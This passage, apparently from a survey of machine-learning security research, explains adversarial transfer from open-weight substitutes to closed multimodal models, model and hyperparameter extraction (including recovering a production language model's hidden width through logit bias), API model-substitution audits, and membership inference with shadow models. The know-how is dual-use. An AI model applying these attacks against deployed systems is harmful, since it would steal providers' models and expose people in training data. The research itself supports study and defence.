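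In a linear model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. A step against the substitute's weights therefore lowers the target's score by exactly the step size times the length of the target's weight vector times the cosine between the two weight vectors. Suppose a spam filter scores messages as 2a + 0b, so its weight vector is (2, 0), with length 2. The attacker's substitute has weights in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the target's. A step of size 1 against the substitute lowers a by 0.8 and b by 0.6, so the target's score falls by 1.6. An attacker who knew the target's weights would have lowered only a, by 1, and the score would have fallen by 2.0.

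If the score must drop by 1.8 for the message to get through, the transferred attack fails where the direct one works. The attacker can make up for this by increasing the step to 1.125. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged distortions transferred so much better than the smallest ones. It also explains why noise had so little effect. With 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the target's gradient, so a random step of size 1 would change this score by less than 0.1.

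Under this rule, a target with a short gradient is harder to fool, whichever substitute the attacker uses. The cosine depends on both models, and the attacker can't calculate it without the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues add that a good substitute should be stable, meaning that its loss would change little if the attacker trained it on a different sample. A complex model tends to have bumps in its loss that come from its particular training records, and an attack can climb one of these without raising the target's loss.

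They tested this on the digits 8 and 9, with 5,900 images for the target and 5,900 different ones for the substitute. The attacker made no queries. Across several types of model, attacks built on simpler substitutes transferred better on average. Substitutes trained on only 20% of the attacker's images did about as well as those trained on all of them. Tests on Android malware gave mostly the same results, except for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests were easy to fool on digits, where the attack changed nearly every pixel, but much harder to fool on malware, where it could add only a few features.

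The rule doesn't explain why two models' gradients should line up. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues partly explain this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries and found them close together in every kind of direction, including ones unrelated to attacks. If two models' boundaries nearly coincide, a step that crosses one will often cross the other. For simple models, they also worked out conditions on the data that guarantee transfer, and they constructed cases in which transfer doesn't happen.

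### When most of the data was not enough

Suciu and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found much lower transfer rates. They trained a digit recogniser with 98.95% accuracy and ran 100 attacks in each experiment, limiting the attacker's knowledge in different ways. Each attack aimed for one particular wrong digit.

| What the attacker had | Success on his own model | Success on the target |
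|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the target | 80% | 80% |
| 70% of the training set | 93% | 18% |
| 80% of the training set, plus similar images | 90% to 96% | 18% to 19% |
| A network with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| A network with fewer neurons | 82% | 20% |
| Only the middle of each image | 67% to 86% | 3% to 7% |

In the middle column, offline tests would have led an attacker with 70% of the data to expect almost every attack to work, but fewer than one in five did.

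Suciu and colleagues concluded that success declines sharply when the attacker lacks some of the training records, but their figures don't quite establish this. The attacker with full knowledge worked on the target itself, while all the others trained their own networks and had success rates of 20% or below. Among these, having 80% of the data plus extra images instead of 70% made almost no difference. The study didn't test an attacker who trained a fresh copy of the same network on all of the data, so the drop could come largely from using a separately trained model.

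The results also conflict with Papernot and colleagues' finding that the substitute's architecture matters little. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the earlier substitutes were closer copies because of how the attacker enlarged the dataset. The tasks also differed, because Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success.

Missing features weakened the attack most. An attacker who doesn't know a self-driving car's camera angle, for example, might train on images that leave out part of what the car sees. This experiment suggests that hiding a system's features can help protect it, at least against an attacker who can't send queries, although Barreno and colleagues had doubted in 2006 that it would.

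The share of the training data an attacker needs therefore depends on the task. A hundred files were enough to attack a simple PDF detector, and about 1,200 images were enough to make a model confuse 8s with 9s. But 35,000 of a deeper network's 50,000 training images were not enough to force a particular wrong answer from it.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Most attackers could not copy the training data of a large commercial model or afford to train a similar one, but they can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and use it as the substitute. This gives them white-box access to a capable model without theft, queries or training. The approach works only if someone has published a model for a similar task. There may be no such model for a target trained on private records, such as a hospital's, so stolen data remains useful for building a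 substitute.

Much of the recent work concerns models that take both images and text. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the substitute is CLIP, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and the targets include the closed models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% against five closed models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier method averaged about 45% on the same tests. The improvement was around 30 percentage points for each version of GPT-5.6, but only 7 for Claude Opus 5 and 10 for Gemini.

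Transfer still depends heavily on how alike the two models are. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tests attacks on models that match images with captions, where an attack succeeds if the right match no longer ranks first. Attacks prepared on the open model ALBEF succeeded every time on ALBEF itself, about 92% of the time on a similar model, and 70% to 75% of the time on two versions of CLIP.

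*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also found that transfer from one model to another can be much easier than transfer back. Attacks prepared on one version of CLIP succeeded about 84% of the time on another version. On ALBEF, they succeeded 32% of the time when the task was to find the caption for an image, and 50% when it was to find the image for a caption. This paper and the earlier one used different methods, so their rates are not strictly comparable.

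## Working out a model's parameters and design from its outputs, 2016 to 2026

Some attackers want the target's own parameters, or at least the design choices behind them, rather than just a substitute that makes the same mistakes. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, train a model and query it over the internet. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for predictions, which only works as a business if the buyers can't copy the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that buyers could copy a model using its predictions, even when the parameters stayed on the provider's computers.

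### Solving for the parameters

Like a linear spam filter, a logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features. It adds a constant called the bias and converts the total into a confidence p between 0 and 1. Taking the log-odds of the confidence reverses the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Every query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. With two features, three queries will do:

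| Input | Confidence | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 |

The bias is −1 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now calculate any prediction without paying for it. For example, the input (1, 1) has a total of 0 and a confidence of 0.5.

Copying the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data, so even a model that was expensive to train may cost very little to copy.

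If the model has more than two classes or a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker searches for parameters that reproduce the target's confidence scores, much as in ordinary training. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries were enough to produce a copy that chose the same class as the original for 99.96% of test inputs.

Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries needed for other attacks. Fredrikson and colleagues' face reconstruction attack took about 20,600 queries per face when the attacker could only query the model, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues copied the face recogniser with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again.

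### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of questions, such as whether a size is above 40. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence. Few leaves share a confidence value given to several decimal places, so an attacker can use it to recognise a leaf.

Suppose a red item of size 50 gets a confidence of 0.8713. The attacker keeps the colour and tries sizes 0 and 100. Both give different confidences, so the tree must split on size. He repeatedly halves the range and finds that the leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60. He then tries other colours. Each new confidence points to a leaf he hasn't explored, and he continues until he has explored them all.

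BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the prediction at the node where the tree could go no further. This let the attacker start with an empty input and uncover the tree from the top down. The method helped most when many leaves had the same label and confidence. A tree trained on a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of the two. The first method's copy agreed with this tree on 92.45% of test inputs, and the top-down method's copy agreed on all of them.

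These are the main results of Tramèr and colleagues for the two services. Every copy agreed with its original on all tested inputs.

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 |
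| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The researchers did not attack any stranger's private model. The income model was harder to copy because Amazon first sorted each numeric input into bins that held equal shares of the training records. The researchers found the edges of the bins by looking for values where the confidence jumped. These edges also leak information about how the training data was distributed.

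### Copying from labels alone

As a defence, returning only labels increases the number of queries an attacker needs but does not always prevent copying. Against a two-class logistic regression, Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a copy in rounds, each time requesting labels for the inputs about which the copy was least certain. This took an average of 827 queries to reach 99% agreement with the original model.

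Copying a logistic regression with more than two classes to above 99.9% agreement took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as when the outputs included confidences. Those queries would still cost only $13 at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. Neural networks were harder to copy. An average of 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement, and the researchers weren't sure that a larger attack would cost less than paying for predictions.

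Rounding the confidences is a milder defence. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks against the multiclass models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but the copies were still much better than those trained on labels alone.

### Inferring settings and architecture

Developers also keep secret the settings they choose before training, called hyperparameters. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, studied a common one, λ. Many algorithms minimise

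loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty grows with the size of the parameters and discourages overfitting. Finding a good λ is expensive because it takes many training runs. The attack relies on the fact that, once training has reached the minimum, a tiny change in any parameter leaves this total almost unchanged. Setting the gradient to zero gives one equation per parameter, and λ is the only unknown if the attacker has the parameters, the training data and the algorithm.

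For example, suppose a model predicts w·x and its only training record has x = 1 and a correct answer of 3. Training minimises (3 − w)² + λw². The gradient is zero at the minimum, so λ = (3 − w)/w. If the trained model has w = 2, λ must be 0.5. Real models have many parameters, each of which gives an equation, and the attacker takes the λ that best fits them all.

The attacker Wang and Gong had in mind has the training data but not λ, because he is a customer who uploads his own data and wants to avoid paying for the search. In a test on Amazon's service, they trained a model on 3% of the data, with an outside tuning service choosing λ. They recovered the hidden parameters with 200 queries and the equation-solving attack, calculated λ, and used it to train on all the data. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the model's accuracy differed by 0.92% from that of the full-price model. Ordinary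 training on a 15% sample cost about the same but gave a difference of 5.1%.

Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, went after the architecture. Ateniese and colleagues had trained a meta-classifier to read properties of the training data from a model's parameters. Oh and colleagues trained one to read a network's design from its outputs:

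1. They trained 10,000 digit recognisers with different designs, which took 40 days of computing on one graphics processor. They discarded the inaccurate ones and added some combinations of networks.
2. They sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of these models and recorded the confidences.
3. They trained the meta-classifier to predict 12 properties of a model from its 1,000 confidences.
4. They tested it on 1,000 other models.

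In another version, they also adjusted the 100 images to make the outputs more revealing. The figures show how often the meta-classifier was right.

| Property | Guessing | Ordinary images | Adjusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Type of activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Training algorithm | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
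| Approximate number of parameters | 12.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| Which part of the data trained it | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 12 properties | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

When the target gave only its top label for each ordinary image, the average fell to 39.5%, barely better than guessing. When it gave only the least likely digit, the average was 54.4%. Accurate networks nearly always give the same top label, but they differ in which digit they rank as least likely.

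These conditions favoured the attacker, whose own networks resembled the target and were trained on the same digit collection. When the target had a design feature that the attacker's networks lacked, such as more layers, the better version of the attack kept at least 70% of its advantage over guessing. *DREAM* (2023) presents a method that can learn from networks trained on different data from the target's.

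Oh and colleagues also tried to identify which of five families a large image classifier belonged to. They identified the family correctly 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. An attacker who knows the family can prepare adversarial examples on its other members. The target's error rate on these examples was 85.7%, slightly higher than the 82.2% for examples prepared on several families at once.

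### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct answer, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. If the target is correct on eight of ten records, a copy that is correct on all ten has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity. To reach 100% fidelity, the copy would have to repeat the target's two mistakes, which would lower its accuracy to 80%.

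An attacker who wants a free version of a paid service needs accuracy, while one preparing evasion or membership inference attacks benefits more from fidelity, because those attacks depend on how the particular model behaves. Randomness in training limits the fidelity of a trained copy, since even two models trained with the same data and settings disagree on some inputs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and hyperparameters, yet the best copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%.

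The strictest goal is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the target for every possible input. Recovering the target's exact parameters is impossible for many networks, because different parameters can give the same outputs. For example, one can reorder the neurons, or often double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the network's outputs.

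Jagielski and colleagues proved that making even a functionally equivalent copy of some small networks would take an astronomical number of queries, because these networks output zero everywhere except in a tiny region that the attacker has to find. Any efficient attack must therefore assume that the target isn't built this way. The researchers then presented the first practical attack that makes a functionally equivalent copy using only queries, for networks with one hidden layer.

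### Reading weights from a network's kinks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the attack to deeper networks. They compared it to breaking a cipher by choosing messages, seeing them encrypted and deducing the key. Unlike ciphers, which designers have spent decades making resistant to such attacks, neural networks are not designed to resist them.

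The method works on networks with ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. If the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off. The slope then changes, which makes a kink in the output.

1. The attacker picks a line through the space of inputs and finds kinks by repeatedly halving intervals.
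2. At each kink, he changes one feature at a time and measures how much the slope differs between the two sides. The difference is proportional to the size of the neuron's weight for that feature.
3. He changes features together to find out which weights have the same sign.
4. Once he has the whole first layer, he calculates its effect and attacks the second layer in the same way.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y − 1) and the network multiplies the result by 3. At the kink, the slope changes by 6 in the x direction and by 3 in the y direction, so x's weight is twice the size of y's. If the attacker raises x and y together, the slope changes by 3. It would have changed by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. The weights are therefore either 2 and −1 or −2 and 1, up to a positive scale factor. The scale doesn't matter because the next layer can compensate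 for it, but the attacker still has to find out on which side of the kink the neuron is active.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit recogniser with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using roughly 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. However, they assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and sees the raw output, calculated with 64-bit precision.

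The running time also grew exponentially with the number of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of active sides, far too many to try. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a step that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters.

In deeper layers, each kink reveals only some of a neuron's weights, because some neurons in the previous layer are switched off at that point. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how an attacker groups the kinks that belong to the same neuron and combines their partial results. An improved grouping method defeated TraintoDefend, a defence applied during training.

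An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can still trace the border between two labels. In a ReLU network, this border is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented the first attack that could in theory recover a functionally equivalent network from labels alone. They reported that extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core.

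The earlier attack is less impressive than it sounds because the tested networks had no more than four neurons, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. With so few neurons, nearly all of the parameters in a large example must be weights on a very long list of inputs. Their own attack needed neither exponential time nor exponentially many queries, although *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questioned this. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) then made the attack several orders of magnitude faster in tests on fully connected networks and a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

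These attacks are still far from working on typical commercial models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the fast versions generally need 64-bit arithmetic and relatively small or simple networks, usually with layers that get narrower. The fast versions didn't apply to the study's larger image models, which used 16-bit arithmetic.

### The width of a production language model

Large language models are even harder to reconstruct this way. They take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount, and they contain many components other than ReLU neurons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from the last layer instead of the first.

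A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, whose length is called the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, which the model then turns into a probability. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a hidden width of only 4,096. All its lists of scores then lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space.

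A model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of 2 might always give the third token a score equal to the sum of the other two scores. An attacker might see the scores (2, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 5), and then (3, 5, 8), which is their sum. However many prompts he tries, he will never find more than two independent lists of scores. The number of independent lists, called the rank of the matrix they form, reveals the hidden width. Rounding errors blur the result slightly in real models, but the cut-off is still sharp. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped growing at its true width of 2,048.

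OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker gives four tokens a bonus large enough to put them in the top five alongside the model's most likely token. The attacker then subtracts the bonus to get their scores relative to that token, and repeats the process with the next four. For each prompt, the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the model's hidden width, rather than for the whole vocabulary.

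With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

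OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones, except for an unknown linear transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. The width is more informative because it usually correlates with the total number of parameters.

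OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defenses, Carlini and colleagues had suggested forbidding users to combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack remains possible because an attacker who sees only the chosen token can adjust the logit biases until two tokens are tied. Removing logit bias would stop the known methods, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as blocking particular words.

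*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes the same weakness, discovered independently. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measurement. Their guess is plausible, but they had no confirmation from OpenAI, unlike Carlini and colleagues.

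### Checking which model is behind an interface

Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as useful to customers because the space in which a model's scores lie works as a signature. In their tests on open models, this space differed even between successive saved versions of the same model. If a provider's scores change but stay in the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes, the last layer has changed too, perhaps because the provider has switched to another model.

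*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that companies hosting open-weight models can save money by secretly serving a smaller model or a compressed version that stores its parameters less precisely. Anyone can download the real model, so an auditor can check for this by generating many answers to a prompt with their own copy and ranking the provider's answer among them by some score. If the provider is serving the real model, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks across many prompts suggest a substitution.

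A provider can also divert only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this using only the returned text. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, affect the whole batch. The test therefore first finds the temperature that best fits the batch, then checks whether too many answers are still extremely surprising.

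Across 26 honest services hosting two open models, the test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. As with membership attacks, precision drops when true cases are rare. If 50 of 1,000 services cheat, a test with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false alarm rate would catch about 35 of them but also flag about 66 honest services, so an auditor should repeat the test before accusing a service.

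Auditing a closed model is harder because the auditor has no copy to compare with. *KBF* (2026) records a fingerprint of a model's knowledge through a trusted route and later compares the service with that fingerprint. The study tested this on 16 commercial services from eight model families. But models with similar designs and training often behave alike, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on behaviour or style are often unreliable against realistic substitutions. It proposes giving a trusted auditor secret material for checking the reasoning summaries that users see.

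## Shadow models and the first membership tests, 2016 to 2020

Homer and colleagues detected one person's DNA in a pool by comparing the pool's published averages with a reference population. Someone who queries a classifier gets only a list of confidences for each record he submits. A confidence of 0.95 is weak evidence of membership by itself, because some records are easy to classify whether or not they were in the training set. The attacker needs to know which confidences are typical for members and which for non-members, and Shokri and colleagues showed in 2016 that he can find out by training models of his own. Unlike the meta-classifier of Ateniese and colleagues, which needs the target's parameters, their attack needs only its outputs.

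### Shadow training step by step

1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data.
2. He trains several shadow models, each on a subset he has chosen, and holds other records back. He uses the same type of model as the target or, if he doesn't know the type, the same commercial service.
3. He queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in". He then queries it with an equal number of records it has never seen and labels those outputs "out".
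4. He sorts the outputs by the true class of the record. For each class, he trains an attack model to predict "in" or "out" from the confidences.
5. He submits the record he is interested in to the target and passes the output to the attack model for that record's class.

The attacker trains a separate attack model for each class because typical confidences differ between classes. For example, a confidence of 0.7 might be high for a rare procedure but low for a common one.

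Suppose the outside user wants to know whether his neighbour, who had a hip replacement, is one of the hospital's 10,000 patients. He has 20,000 records from other hospitals, including 500 hip replacements, and trains four shadow models, each on a random half of the records. About 250 of the hip patients are in each model's training half and 250 are outside it, so he gets about 1,000 outputs labelled "in" and 1,000 labelled "out". The models' confidence in a hip replacement is above 0.9 for 600 of the "in" outputs and 200 of the "out" outputs.

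The hospital's model gives the neighbour's record a confidence of 0.95. Three quarters of the shadow outputs in that range came from members, so the neighbour has about a 75% chance of being a member. This assumes that the chance was 50% before the test. If only one in ten local hip patients went to this hospital, the same output would raise the chance from 10% to 25%. A real attack model uses the whole list of confidences, so it can also detect subtler patterns, such as how the remaining probability is spread over the other procedures.

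### Shadow data without real records

Shokri and colleagues tested three ways to train shadow models without clean records from the same population.

The first method uses the target model to search for plausible records. The attacker picks a class, starts with a random record, and changes some features at random, keeping each set of changes only if the target's confidence in the class rises. When too many attempts in a row fail, he changes fewer features at a time. Once the class is the target's top choice and the confidence passes a threshold, he accepts the record with a probability equal to the confidence, and otherwise continues searching. The researchers made 30,000 shopping records this way, each with 600 yes-or-no features. Each record took 156 queries on average, for a total of nearly 4.7 million, which a provider might well notice. They warned that the search may fail for inputs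 like high-resolution photographs, which have too many possibilities to explore.

The second way requires only population statistics. If 30% of customers buy milk and 5% buy nappies, the attacker fills in each feature separately with those probabilities. This needs no queries but loses the links between features, such as that people who buy nappies also tend to buy baby food.

These are the results of attacks on a shopping model trained with Google's service:

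| Shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Records found by searching the target | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Records made from population statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% |

The search worked well for most classes, but its precision was below 10% for a few. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training set, so the target was rarely confident about them and gave the search little guidance.

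The third way uses a noisy version of real data, which can still be useful to an attacker. The researchers tested it on a model trained on people's location check-ins in Bangkok. Replacing 10% of the features in the shadow data with random values lowered the attack's precision only from 67.8% to 66.6%, and replacing 20% lowered it to 61.3%.

### Overfitting and the number of classes

The main experiment used 10,000 shopping histories, which the researchers had grouped into 100 shopping styles. For the median class, the attack had a precision of 94% against a model trained with Google's service and 74% against one trained with Amazon's default settings, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures appear as accuracy in the paper's introduction but as precision in its detailed results. With recall close to 100%, a precision of 74% means that the attack also flags about 35 of every 100 non-members,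 while 94% means that it flags about six.

The attack was much weaker on some other models trained with Google's service. In this table, MNIST is the collection of handwritten digits, and Adult is census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Data | Classes | Target's accuracy on members | Target's accuracy on others | Attack's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
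| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Locations | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Adult | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

Overfitting explains much of the pattern. The Adult model was almost as accurate on new records as on its training records, and the attack on it did no better than guessing. The number of classes also seems to matter. The confidences add up to 1, so with two classes the attacker learns only one number from each query. With 100 classes, the attacker learns much more, and the model has to pick up finer details to tell the classes apart. The shopping results can't fully separate the two causes, because the models with more classes also overfitted more.

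The gap between a model's training and test accuracy only partly predicts how much the model leaks about its training data. Among the 100-class shopping models, the gap was 34 percentage points for the one trained with Google's service and 47 and 50 for two trained with Amazon's, yet the attack worked best on the Google model. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect how much it leaks.

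Precision can also differ widely between classes. For the hospital records, it was above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20. It was generally higher for classes with fewer training records, so patients who had an uncommon procedure may be more exposed than the overall precision of 65.7% suggests.

### One shadow model, then none

Training dozens of shadow models through a paid service is expensive, and the attacker may not know the target's design or have data similar to its training data. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) dropped these requirements one by one in *ML-Leaks*.

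They began with one shadow model and one attack model for all classes. The attack model used only the three highest confidences, sorted from high to low, without class names. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, this attack reached 95% precision and 95% recall. An attack using ten shadow models and 100 attack models reached 95% precision and 94% recall. The results changed little when the shadow model had a different architecture from the target.

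They then trained the shadow model on unrelated data. They used a shadow model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic to produce training examples for an attack on the CIFAR-100 photograph classifier, and the attack had a precision of 94% and a recall of 93%. This works because the sorted confidences of overfitted models look similar whatever the subject. In both models, one very high value followed by two tiny ones suggests that the input was in the training data. The text classifier would be useless as a substitute model because it can't classify photographs.

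Salem and colleagues tested for membership without a shadow model. They measured the target model's highest confidence score, or how evenly it spread its confidence across classes, and flagged a record as training data if the measurement passed a threshold. This was still effective on several data sets.

The CIFAR-100 results come from a very easy target, however. The photograph classifier labelled only 22% of new images correctly, so it had mostly memorised its training set. Few developers would release such a model, and a well-trained one would reveal less about its training data.

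### Advantage and the loss threshold

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave a formal account of the link between overfitting and membership inference. They described the attack as a game:

1. Someone trains a model on records drawn at random from a population.
2. He flips a coin. If it lands heads, he picks a record from the training set, and if tails, he draws a new one from the population.
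3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

The attacker's advantage is

2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. An attacker who flags 60% of members and 20% of non-members has an advantage of 0.4.

Suppose the attacker flags every record that the model classifies correctly as a member of the training set. His true positive rate is the model's accuracy on its training set, and his false positive rate is its accuracy on other records. His advantage is the difference between the two accuracies, known as the generalisation gap. For the Texas hospital model, it is about 15 percentage points. An attacker who knows the records' correct labels can gain an advantage at least as large as the gap against any classifier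 that has one, even if the classifier outputs only labels.

This simple test provides a baseline for the results of Shokri and colleagues. On the MNIST model, it would have had a precision of 51.5%, almost the same as the 51.7% they achieved with shadow training. On the 100-class shopping model, its precision would have been only 60%, so most of the attack's 93.5% came from patterns in the confidences.

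Yeom and colleagues also tested an attack that compares the model's loss on a record with its average training loss, a figure that developers often publish. The attack needs only one query and no shadow models. Both this attack and shadow training had recall above 99% on all three image collections, but this attack had lower precision.

| Data | Precision of the loss threshold | Precision of shadow training |
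|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4% | 72% to 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | Above 99% |

Yeom and colleagues called their precision only slightly lower, which is fair for the first two rows. But on CIFAR-100, the lower precision means wrongly flagging about 14 of every 100 non-members instead of at most one. Many researchers still preferred the simpler method. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) cites this work as evidence that a threshold on confidence performs nearly as well as a trained attack model, and uses the threshold for most of its tests. An attacker who doesn't know where to set the threshold can still train a shadow model to find out.

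Overfitting is enough to leak membership, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it isn't necessary. They imagined a dishonest supplier of training software who shares a secret key with the attacker. For each training record, the software uses the key to create some random-looking inputs and labels, and adds them to the training set. To test a record, the attacker uses the key to recreate its added inputs. If the model gives all of them the expected labels, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set. With three added inputs per record, this attack had an advantage of at least 0.9 on all three image collections once the networks were large enough. The models lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy, so a customer who checked only accuracy might not notice.

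### Membership from labels alone

The attacks based on confidence scores fail if the target returns only its top label. The test that flags correctly classified records as members still works, but it can't tell a member from a non-member if the model classifies both correctly.

When Shokri and colleagues ran their attack using only the predicted labels, it was 66% accurate on shopping records and 73% on hospital stays, compared with 92% and 83% when it used the full list of confidences. The label-only attack may have done no better than guessing that every correctly classified record was in the training set. That simpler test would have scored about 67% and 73% if the two models classified nearly all of their own training records correctly.

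*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes how to extract more from labels by altering the record and seeing whether the label changes. A model tends to be more confident about its training records, so they usually lie further from the decision boundary and can withstand larger changes. The attacker can measure this in several ways:

- He can search for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, as in an evasion attack. A large distance suggests a member.
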